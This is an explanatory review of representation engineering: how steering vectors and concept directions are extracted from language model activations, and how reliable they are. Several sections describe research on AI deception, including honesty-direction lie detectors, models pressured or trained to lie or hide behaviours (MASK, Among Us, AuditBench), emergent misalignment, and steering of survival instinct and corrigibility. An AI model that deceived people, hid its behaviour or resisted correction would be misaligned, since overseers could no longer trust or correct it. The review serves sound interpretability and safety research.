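# The Reliability of Representation Engineering in Large Language Models

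## How concept directions are found and used, and what reliability means

Representation engineering is a set of techniques for studying and changing the behaviour of large language models by working on the numbers a model computes internally (its activations), usually without changing its prompt or trained weights. A researcher picks a concept, such as honesty or sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear), and looks for a direction in those numbers that goes with it. The researcher can then measure how far the model's internal state lies along that direction, or push the state along it and see what the model writes. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out the approach under that name and applied it to concepts including honesty, power-seeking and emotion. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language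 Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 130 papers. Some writers call the approach "activation engineering" or "activation steering".

Concept directions are appealing partly because they are quick to make and easy to control. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a direction, and an operator can turn steering on or off for each request. An internal measure of honesty would also help anyone who suspects that a model's output doesn't reliably reflect what it has computed. These methods are much less useful if repeating the search produces a different direction, or if a direction works on one question and has the opposite effect on the next.

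### From text to logits

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which might become token number 1777 and then a long list starting with 0.41. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on each token's list separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each block computes an update and adds it to the list instead of overwriting the list.

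The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's original list and the outputs of all the layers so far. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 Meta model used in much of the early reliability research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. An activation is the list at one layer for one token. In this model, it can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a direction is a way of changing all 4,096 numbers in fixed proportions.

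After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If "A" scores 3 higher than "B", the model gives "A" about twenty times the probability of "B", since e³ is about 20. The model then picks a next token, appends it and starts again.

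Layers pass information forward by adding to the residual stream, so a researcher can also add a vector to it partway through the model. Later layers receive this vector in the same way as an earlier layer's output, and according to Elhage and colleagues, it stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This makes the intervention easy to carry out, but whether concepts are represented as directions in the stream is a separate empirical question.

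### Extracting a direction

The mean difference is the most common way to build a steering vector for a language model, according to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies the technique to a network that generates particle-physics data. Most reliability studies test the version from Panickssery and colleagues, who call it contrastive activation addition.

Finding a concept direction starts with contrastive pairs, which are two inputs that differ, ideally, only in whether they show the concept. For example, one question tells the model that its users would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The researcher makes two copies, one ending in the letter A and the other in the letter B. Everything before the last letter is the same, so the question's subject, length and tone should cancel when one copy's activation is subtracted from the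 other's, but the difference between the letters remains. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter, whatever the question was about. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore randomises which letter stands for the behaviour, so that the difference between "A" and "B" averages out over the dataset. Zou and colleagues instead paired the same text with opposite instructions, for example to be honest and to lie.

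The next step is to run both copies through the model and store one activation from each, at a chosen layer and token. Braun used 250 pairs per behaviour and stored the layer 13 activation at the answer letter. The choice of layer 13 comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, measured the effect on 50 held-out questions and found the largest effects at layer 13 and the adjacent layers. Tan and colleagues chose layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, a model from Alibaba. Others average activations over all tokens, or use the output of single attention heads instead of the residual stream.

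With n pairs, and with a(x) for the activation that input x produces, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})\right]$$

where the plus sign marks the input that shows the behaviour. Averaging and subtracting can go in either order, so v is also the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first pair of activations is (5, 2) and (1, 1), with a difference of (4, 1), and the second is (4, 3) and (2, 4), with a difference of (2, −1). The mean difference is (3, 0). The first number remains because its difference is positive in both pairs, while the differences in the second number cancel, which is desirable if they are noise. But *Who Moved My Z Boson?* points out that single pairs can have large responses that still cancel in the mean, leaving no trace in the finished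 vector.

An extraction run is one complete pass through these steps. A repeat run may use different pairs, different wording, a different layer or a different token, and recent work varies the method further. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) covers 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose activations each contain 5,376 numbers. Its positive input is "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, and it subtracts the average activation over 100 unrelated nouns instead of the activation from a matched negative input.

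### Reading and steering

To read a concept off a new input, one projects its activation on the direction. Zou and colleagues use the plain dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up. Braun puts the result on a more readable scale. With μ for the midpoint between the positive and the negative mean,

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,(a-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}$$

so that an average positive activation scores 1 and an average negative one scores −1. In the constructed case the midpoint is (3, 2.5), and a new activation of (4, 7) scores 0.67. A monitor would raise an alarm above some threshold.

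Steering replaces the activation a with a + λv while the model runs. The multiplier λ is the steering strength, and a negative strength pushes the activation in the opposite direction. If v is (3, 0), a strength of 2 changes the activation (4, 7) to (10, 7). In a demonstration by Panickssery and colleagues, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at strength 2, Llama 2 generated a reply calling this a great idea. At −2, it generated a refusal to recommend the diet. Human readers and GPT-4 both rated the text as worse at larger strengths.

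Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token. The effect of a given strength also depends on the vector's length. Most experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* use strength 4 at layer 37, with vectors of average length 4,664. The same strength would change the model's activations far less with a vector of length 1.

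Reading and steering give different kinds of evidence. A projection that tracks honesty shows only a correlation, since the direction may follow honesty or something that usually comes with it. If changing the activation changes the behaviour, that is evidence of a cause. Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that works well for reading a concept may not work well for controlling it, and they add two stricter tests. One removes the activity along the direction and checks whether performance falls, which would show that the model needs that activity. The other removes the concept, restores only the activity along the direction and checks whether performance recovers.

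### Other ways to get the vector

The simplest alternative uses a single pair of prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this early method, activation addition, which uses the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts as the vector. Because there are no other pairs to average over, the vector also reflects any incidental differences in wording.

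Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads most. Zou and colleagues apply it to the differences between paired activations and keep the first component. They first flip the sign of every second difference, because the standard procedure subtracts the average. If all the differences ran from negative to positive, subtracting the average would remove the shift the researcher is looking for. The component has no natural sign, since v and −v describe the same spread. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, chooses the sign by checking that positive activations project higher on average than negative ones. Wehner and colleagues relay a more serious objection, that the direction of greatest spread may not be the one that separates positive from negative examples.

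A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to tell positive activations from negative ones. Its weights form a vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and this vector can be used for steering. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) scales the vector to length 1 and orients it so that higher projections correspond to the presence of the concept. When activations vary much more in some directions than in others, the best boundary may not be perpendicular to the line between the class means, in which case the probe and the mean difference point in different directions. The probe often classifies better, but it doesn't show how strongly to steer, which is one reason Tan and colleagues prefer the mean difference. The length of the mean difference is already in proportion to the model's activations, so a steering strength of 1 means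 roughly the same thing across layers and concepts.

The last method starts from the desired output. The researcher keeps the model's weights fixed, adds a vector to the activations, and adjusts that vector by gradient descent (many small corrections, each in the direction that most reduces the error) until the desired answer becomes likely. According to Wehner and colleagues, an early attempt fitted one vector to each input, and those vectors failed on other inputs; later work trains one vector on many examples. Such a vector is trained to change the output on those examples, so its success there does not show whether the model produces a similar vector when it reads text that expresses the concept.

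### The linear representation hypothesis

As described here, all these methods produce one vector for a concept and apply it to every input. That makes sense if the model represents the concept as a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 formulation: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." The strong version, that this holds for all the features a network uses, has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that it holds for some features, is enough for steering research, and it is hard to refute because a failure on one concept is little evidence about another.

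Lee and colleagues also report a three-part statement of the hypothesis that matches the steps of the method. The first part is that all contrastive pairs for a concept differ within a shared subspace; otherwise, averaging their differences would mix unlike things. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, which reading requires. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept, which steering requires. A proof connects the three parts, but it applies only to a model's last layer, and most steering takes place in the middle layers.

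The range of inputs a linearity claim covers also matters. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so a vector that works on inputs like those it came from shows only local linearity. Tan and colleagues point out that the linear representation hypothesis is stronger, because it requires a single direction that holds across the whole space, and that a steering vector needs this to work well when prompts change. Lee and colleagues go further and consider a claim about linear representation well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. By that standard, "the model has an honesty direction" is not yet testable.

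### Measuring the effect of steering

Most studies of steering reliability use questions with two answers, because a single number can then measure the effect. Propensity is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the opposing answer. Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive value means the answer that shows the behaviour is more likely. Probabilities would rank the cases in the same order, but Tan and colleagues expect the logit difference to respond more linearly to changes in the activations.

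They measure propensity at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line through the results, and call its slope the steerability. A steep positive slope means that the vector works as intended, a slope near zero means that it has little effect, and a negative slope means that it has the opposite effect. An input with a negative slope is called anti-steerable. The calculation can use one input or the average over a dataset, and the results can be very different.

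Take two constructed inputs at three strengths:

| | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | −3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Input B | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Average | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Steering increases the behaviour on average but reduces it on input B. Average propensity rises by 1.2 for each unit of strength, and the mean probability of the behaviour goes from 39% to 55% to 70%. On B, the probability falls from about 60% without steering to 45% at strength 1, so the model switches to the answer that doesn't show the behaviour. If the behaviour were refusing dangerous requests, an operator who looked only at the averages in the bottom row would turn the strength up and make refusal less likely on B. The averages hide this failure because input A moves five times as far as B, in the opposite direction. Average propensity would still rise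 if there were two or three inputs like B for every one like A.

A mean should therefore be reported with the share of anti-steerable inputs, which is one half here. Braun counts this share slightly differently, by comparing propensity at strengths 1 and 0 instead of using the fitted slope. The two counts agree when propensity changes linearly with strength, but they can disagree otherwise. For example, an input with propensities of 0, 1 and 0.8 at strengths −1, 0 and 1 has a fitted slope of 0.4, yet turning the vector on lowers its propensity by 0.2. Comparing rates from two studies therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

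### Three kinds of reliability

Calling a concept direction reliable may mean that a second extraction run gives the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) tests this by repeatedly splitting the topics of its contrastive pairs into two random halves and comparing the directions from each half. No topic appears in both halves, since shared topics would inflate the agreement. The paper distinguishes this measure from probe accuracy, which shows that the information is present and linearly readable but not that a given method will find the same vector twice. The raw cosine also needs a baseline, because two runs for "pride" that agree fairly well are of limited use if both agree equally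 well with "arrogance". *From Stories to Features* (2026) therefore compares the agreement between runs for each of 1,036 concepts with that concept's similarity to its nearest neighbor.

Reliability can also mean that the effect repeats on other inputs, on a different task (such as open-ended writing when the vector was extracted from multiple-choice questions), or in another family of models. Across model families, researchers normally reuse the method rather than the vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers, for example, cannot be added to an activation of 5,376 numbers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* extracts separate vectors even for the base and instruction-trained versions of the same model.

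The effect may also not be specific to the concept, since adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will disturb the model and may change its answers. The control is a null direction, a vector of the same length that should not carry the concept, such as a random one. If the null direction shifts the behaviour as much as the honesty vector does, the honesty vector has not been shown to have anything to do with honesty.

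A direction can have one of these properties without the others. If a researcher always puts the sycophantic answer under the letter B, repeated runs could return nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1, even though a good part of that direction would be the difference between two letters. Conversely, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers two models and five traits, reports that vectors pointing in clearly different directions can have equivalent effects on behaviour. Which of these vectors is used matters a great deal for a claim that a particular direction is where the model represents honesty, but it may not matter to someone who only wants a less sycophantic chatbot, as long as the vector works on nearly every input.

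## Three views of what concept directions show

Researchers largely agree that adding a vector to a model's activations can change what the model writes, but they disagree about what this shows. Some think that models represent many concepts as directions that researchers can find and use, and they blame most failures on poor extraction or tuning (the representation view). Others think that the effects are real but depend so heavily on the behaviour, the data and the model that researchers must measure them again for each new use (the case-by-case view). A third group argues that a vector that changes behaviour gives an operator a way to influence the model, but may not be how the model itself represents the concept (the handle view).

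### The representation view: the 2023 claims

Zou and colleagues tested two ways of choosing Llama 2 Chat's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first, the standard multiple-choice scoring, takes the answer with the highest probability. The second uses the activations' projections on a truthfulness direction that they extracted from the model. At best, the second method raised accuracy from 31.0% to 58.9% with 7 billion parameters, from 35.9% to 54.2% with 13 billion and from 29.9% to 69.8% with 70 billion. They concluded that the models contain a consistent internal concept of truth and often give answers that conflict with it, the largest model most of all.

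They extracted this direction from three sets of examples: 50 from another benchmark, five that Llama 2 had generated, and six from TruthfulQA's standard prompt. All three sets gave similar accuracy, which they took as further evidence of a single concept, but different directions can give similar accuracy. Simply asking the 13-billion-parameter model to describe how truthful each answer was also did nearly as well, with 50.3% accuracy against 49.6% to 54.2% for the directions. The directions had a far clearer advantage on the 7-billion-parameter model, where they reached at least 55.0% and asking reached 32.2%.

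Their honesty direction distinguished held-out examples of instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty with over 90% accuracy. They built a lie detector by summing its scores across the middle 20 layers at each token. In one demonstration, a model plays a student who threw away the teacher's gradebook and must now report a grade. The model admits to the D−, but the detector registers some dishonesty at that point, where the model gave "C" a probability of 37.3% and "D" 39.8%. The detector also responded to the words "say that I did better" in a sentence about why lying would be wrong, so it may partly respond to the topic of lying as well as the act.

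The paper's best-known result is a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, from 35.9% to 54.0% with the 13-billion-parameter model. For each input, Zou and colleagues ran the model twice, once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, and steered with the difference between the two activations. This takes more than three times the computation. Using one fixed vector for all questions raised accuracy to 42.4%, and on the smaller model only from 31.0% to 34.1%. The larger gain is good evidence that activations carry usable information about truthfulness, but weaker evidence about whether one direction will work on every input.

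### Does the method add anything to a classifier?

Scott Alexander's essay *The Road To Honest AI* introduced these results to a wider audience. It presented the honesty direction as a makeshift lie detector and concluded that "hallucinations" are really lies, since the honesty reading falls when a model makes things up. A reply, *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, objected that the essay overstated what was new. Researchers had long trained linear classifiers on activations, and in the original paper's comparison an ordinary classifier detected the concept just as well.

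That comparison used Llama 2 13B Chat and the concept of utility, meaning how good a described situation is for the person in it. Zou and colleagues found directions using several methods and tested each in three ways: classifying new scenarios, steering the model's continuations of 250 unfinished ones, and removing the direction to see whether accuracy dropped. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, classified best, but steering with its direction barely changed the text. The mean difference did best overall across the three tests.

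The main defence of the method is that its directions can also be used to edit behaviour. Zou and colleagues had argued that a reading method deserves more trust if it also gives control. The respondent acknowledges the point and links to an earlier response, signed Dan H., to a similar objection, but doubts that it matters much. In the respondent's view, lie detection alone doesn't require editing, and anyone who wants to edit should compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning. The respondent expects a moderate benefit at most, and finds no case in the paper where the new method reads well and an ordinary classifier reads badly.

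It also offers a different account of honesty steering, in which subtracting the honesty vector could make the model process the text as though it already contained lies. The model would then continue lying, much as it might after a prompt full of false answers. A vector for having already lied could therefore change behaviour without being any use for detecting when the model is about to lie.

The finding that classifier directions work for detecting a concept and mean differences work for steering has not held in every case. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a case where the classifier's direction steered the model and the mean difference failed, although the two directions came from different layers.

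### Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested steering on seven behaviours. The table gives the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, averaged over 50 held-out questions, at three steering strengths. Corrigibility here means accepting changes to oneself, and myopic reward means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

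| Behaviour | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

For six behaviours, adding the vector strengthened the behaviour and subtracting it weakened it. Sycophancy hardly changed, and adding its vector slightly lowered it. Steering often added to the effect of a prompt. For example, a system prompt asking for corrigible behaviour raised the probability of that behaviour from 0.57 to 0.79, and the vector raised it further to 0.93. A vector from the base model also steered the chat model, which suggests that chat training left some of the relevant structure in place.

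GPT-4 rated free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter model for each behaviour. The average score for myopic reward rose from 1.65 to 4.38, while the score for refusal stayed at 4.62. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that steering did little harm to general knowledge, because the average probability of the correct answer on a two-option version of the MMLU exam was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But guessing would give 0.5, so a drop from 0.63 to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's margin over chance.

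### One honesty direction against four kinds of dishonesty

Those models are now three years old. The best recent evidence for the representation view comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* extracted one honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on forms of dishonesty with quite different causes.

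Herbster and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts, identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model generated honest and dishonest replies from these prompts. The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and trained a logistic regression classifier to separate the honest replies from the dishonest ones. They used the classifier's weights as the direction, which was close to the difference between the two groups' mean activations. They searched all 80 layers and chose layer 26.

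They applied the direction in three ways. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. Target and mirror steering change a token only if its projection falls on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. Target steering moves the projection to a fixed value on the honest side, while mirror steering moves it across the boundary by an amount proportional to how far it was from the boundary.

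| Test | Why the model is dishonest | Measure | Unsteered | Target / mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | The prompt pressures it to lie | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% / 75.5% |
| Among Us | Two impostors must deceive the crew to win | Crew's win rate | 49% | 95% / 80% |
| AuditBench | Training taught it to hide a behaviour | Hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% over both methods |
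| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning on risky financial data made it broadly misaligned | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% / 74.6% |

In the last two tests, the direction came from the original model and was used to steer a later, fine-tuned version. Steering only partly repaired the fine-tuned model in the last row, since honesty was not its only problem. Fine-tuning had raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Target steering lowered the rate to 24.2%, and mirror steering lowered it to 20.8%.

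Herbster and colleagues repeated two of their four tests on Qwen3.6-27B with a newly extracted direction. The MASK score rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%, depending on the method, and the crew again won more games of Among Us. They did not repeat the other two tests because they had the necessary fine-tuned models only for Llama. The best layer was 32 of 64, proportionally deeper than in Llama, so researchers have to search for the best layer again in each new model.

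An earlier attempt to steer models towards honesty cut dishonesty on MASK by about 15%. Herbster and colleagues cut it by 60% and attribute much of the difference to better contrastive pairs and layer choice. The representation view predicts that these changes would help. Uniform steering also reached 77.1% on MASK, so the selective methods can't account for most of the improvement.

The results have two weaknesses. First, target steering lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 82.2% to 65.8%, so the impostors steered this way in Among Us may have lost partly because they played worse. Herbster and colleagues attribute the result to honesty, arguing that their selective methods do not damage the model's abilities. The 80% for mirror steering is safer evidence, as that method lowered MMLU accuracy by only about three points. Second, much of the effect may come from weakening the instruction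 to lie before the model starts its answer. On the paper's own test of 112 scenarios, steering every token, including the prompt, raised honesty from 24 out of 100 to between 62 and 77, while steering only the tokens of the reply raised it to between 38 and 42.

Refusal is another common example for this view, since several studies have found directions that make chat models refuse more or less often.

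### The case-by-case view

Someone who holds the case-by-case view can accept all of these numbers and still object to the usual inference from them, because averages can hide anti-steerable inputs. Tan and colleagues found that almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable for some behaviours. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families and found no improvement in many of them, though it studied three steering methods other than contrastive activation addition.

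On this view, some behaviours are poor targets for steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) concludes that steering is unreliable when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour. Braun also notes that vectors generalise best when the model already shows the behaviour without steering.

Some evidence fits both this position and the representation view. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other, so steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. A supporter of the representation view could reply that those datasets were bad and that better pairs would fix the problem, but a result from Braun and colleagues counts against this. They built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but each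 had highly variable effects and none was clearly best, so changing the prompt format, at least, was not enough to fix the problem.

Steering may also have a limit that no extraction method can remove. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) keeps the assumption that concepts are linear but drops the one that different concepts are perpendicular. In the resulting geometry, the effect of steering depends on the input. If this is right, a single honesty vector would work better on some inputs than on others even if the model represents honesty as a direction.

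Herbster and colleagues' work on Llama and Qwen also gives this view some support. Target steering for honesty lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points and Qwen's by less than one, a difference they could only have found by testing both models.

### The handle view

The handle view would hold even if steering worked on every input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains why by sorting claims according to the evidence they need. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the activations are the model's refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around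 a model's safeguards). Claims about what would have made the model refuse one particular prompt need even stronger evidence.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, two explanations of a steering vector may fit every existing measurement of the model's behaviour and differ only in their predictions for a test that nobody has run.

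*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Some changes to an activation have almost no effect on later layers, so adding such a change to a steering vector leaves the output almost the same. For example, if an activation had two numbers and the second had no effect on later layers, the vectors (3, 0) and (3, 5) would steer identically despite pointing in different directions. Behaviour alone could not show which of them, if either, the model uses for the concept. The paper accepts that steering works but disputes the further claim that a working vector represents a concept such as honesty or formality.

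A defender of the representation view might answer that both vectors contain the same effective part, (3, 0), and that this part is the representation. This is reasonable if later layers are insensitive to the same changes on every input. If those changes differ between inputs, the effective part does too, and there may be no single vector to call the representation.

The disagreement affects how to interpret the experiment on emergent misalignment. Because the original model's honesty vector still worked after fine-tuning, Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. On the handle view, this doesn't follow, since the fine-tuned model could represent honesty differently and still respond to the old vector. A vector can even detect a concept well but suppress it when added, as Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found in *Inverted Detection and Control in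 Steering Vectors*.

This matters most to someone who plans to use the vector as a lie detector or in untested situations, because they would be relying on its past success without understanding why it works.

### Where the views part

The representation and case-by-case views differ most in what they predict as methods improve. Under the representation view, if researchers keep the test questions fixed and use better pairs, layers and strengths, the share of inputs that move the wrong way should fall close to zero. Under the case-by-case view, a substantial share should remain for some behaviours. The handle view is compatible with either outcome because it mainly concerns what successful steering would prove and predicts little about how well steering will work.

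The table lists what to expect under each view. Some of these predictions appear in the papers above, and others are inferences from the views.

| Question | Representation view | Case-by-case view | Handle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a second extraction run give the same direction? | Yes, given enough clean pairs | For some concepts and datasets | It may, but the same recipe can return the same vector twice without finding the model's own representation |
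| Does the effect hold from one input to the next? | Yes, with few exceptions after tuning | Often not, and the failure rate depends on the behaviour | Either result is possible |
| Does the direction carry over to open-ended text and other tasks? | Yes, because the model uses the same concept there | Sometimes, so each task needs its own test | Success on tested tasks gives no guarantee for untested ones |
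| Do results repeat across model families? | Yes, after a new extraction and a new search for the layer | In some families and not in others | Either result is possible |
| Would any push of the same size do as well? | No, random vectors should do much less | It depends on the behaviour and the strength | A random vector may do little, but many altered versions of the concept vector should work equally well |
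| Is it the direction the model uses? | Probably, if it passes reading, steering and removal tests | A good result for one concept says little about another | Tests of behaviour alone cannot answer this |
| What predicts failure? | Poor pairs, or the wrong layer or strength | Properties of the behaviour and its data, such as pairs whose differences point in many directions | A difference between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use |

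## Whether repeating the extraction gives the same direction

A second extraction run with the same model, pairs, wording, layer and token returns the same mean difference, because the calculation is only an average. Changing any of these can change the direction. If a model generates the example texts, the random seed used to sample them can also affect the direction. Retraining the model from a different random start may give it a completely different arrangement of activations. Larger datasets reduce the variation from drawing different pairs, but they do little to reduce the variation from other sources.

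### Why more pairs help

Suppose each pair's activation difference is a true mean of length m, the same for every pair, plus noise that is independent from pair to pair and has an average squared length of s². Averaging n pairs leaves the true mean unchanged and shrinks the noise's average squared length to s²/n. In a space of thousands of dimensions the remaining noise is usually almost perpendicular to the true mean, so by Pythagoras' theorem the steering vector has a squared length of about m² + s²/n. Its cosine similarity with the true mean is m divided by its length:

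$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + s^2/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/(n m^2)}}$$

Directions extracted from two separate sets of pairs each have their own noise, so they agree less with each other than with the true mean. The expected cosine similarity between the two directions is the square of the expression above.

Braun's measurements of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat give realistic values for s². Single activation differences were about twice as long as the mean difference for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. By Pythagoras again, a ratio of 2 implies that s² is about 3m², and a ratio of 4 implies about 15m². The table also includes a harder case, 25m². The first number in each cell is the expected cosine similarity with the true mean, and the second is the expected similarity between two separate runs.

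| Pairs per run | s² = 3m² | s² = 15m² | s² = 25m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.80 |
| 250 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.91 |

Averaging removes only the noise that differs from pair to pair. A bias that all pairs share, such as a fixed answer letter, remains in the average however many pairs are used. If that bias is as long as the true mean and perpendicular to it, repeated runs agree more closely as pairs are added, but the extracted vector converges to a direction 45° from the concept, at a cosine of 0.71. Close agreement between runs therefore shows that there are enough pairs, but not that the pairs isolate the concept. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. A hundred pairs built from ten templates may reduce noise little more than ten independent pairs would.

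### How many pairs are enough in practice

To test convergence, Braun used the mean difference over 500 pairs as a reference vector for each behaviour and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawn 25 times at each size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

A direction extracted from new pairs would match the reference somewhat less closely than Braun's subsets did, because Braun drew those subsets from the same 500 pairs used for the reference. If s² is 25m², the directions from a 150-pair subset and the full 500 pairs should have a cosine similarity of 0.95, while directions from two separate sets of 150 pairs should have a similarity of only 0.86.

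Directions extracted from small samples are much less stable. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied so much that real differences between prompt formats could not be detected. With 200 to 500 pairs, vectors from repeated draws agreed at above 0.99, though draws that large from a dataset of 1,000 questions share many questions.

The largest test is in *From Stories to Features*, which builds its vectors from synthetic stories that show a concept or its opposite. Independent vectors from 8 stories per side had a median cosine similarity of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories per side, it was 0.91 to 0.93. The formula fits these results well. Applying it to the similarity at 8 stories gives an s² of about 9 to 13 times m², which predicts a similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128.

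Even so, the 8-story vectors already classified stories fairly well. Given one story that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, the typical vector scored the first higher 81% to 93% of the time. By the same calculation, more than half of such a vector's squared length is noise, but it can still classify because the two sets of stories differ little along the noisy part.

The paper also gives an example of shared bias. Two language models each wrote half of the stories. Vectors from random halves of the full set, with 500 stories per side, agreed at 0.994 or better, but vectors from the two models' separate halves agreed at only about 0.87. A researcher who used stories from only one model would get a very stable vector that still depended on which model wrote them.

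### Changing the wording

Braun and colleagues' seven prompt formats differ in whether they include the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average similarity of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.016, according to *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). A similarity of 0.07 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the two vectors are 86° apart. Each vector came from 250 pairs, so sampling noise cannot explain a gap that large.

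These vectors had similar average effects, but Braun's longer analysis shows that they can succeed on different questions. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations often above 0.8. Correlations on individual questions were much more mixed, and the vector from worked examples alone was negatively correlated with many of the others. The proof that many vectors can behave alike may explain part of this pattern, but these vectors behaved differently on some inputs.

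The prompt formats whose directions converged fastest did not steer the model better. With prompts that had an instruction but no answer, ten pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 for most behaviours. Braun wrote the instructions for each behaviour rather than for each question, so the contrast between the encouraging and discouraging text recurs across pairs and remains after averaging, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

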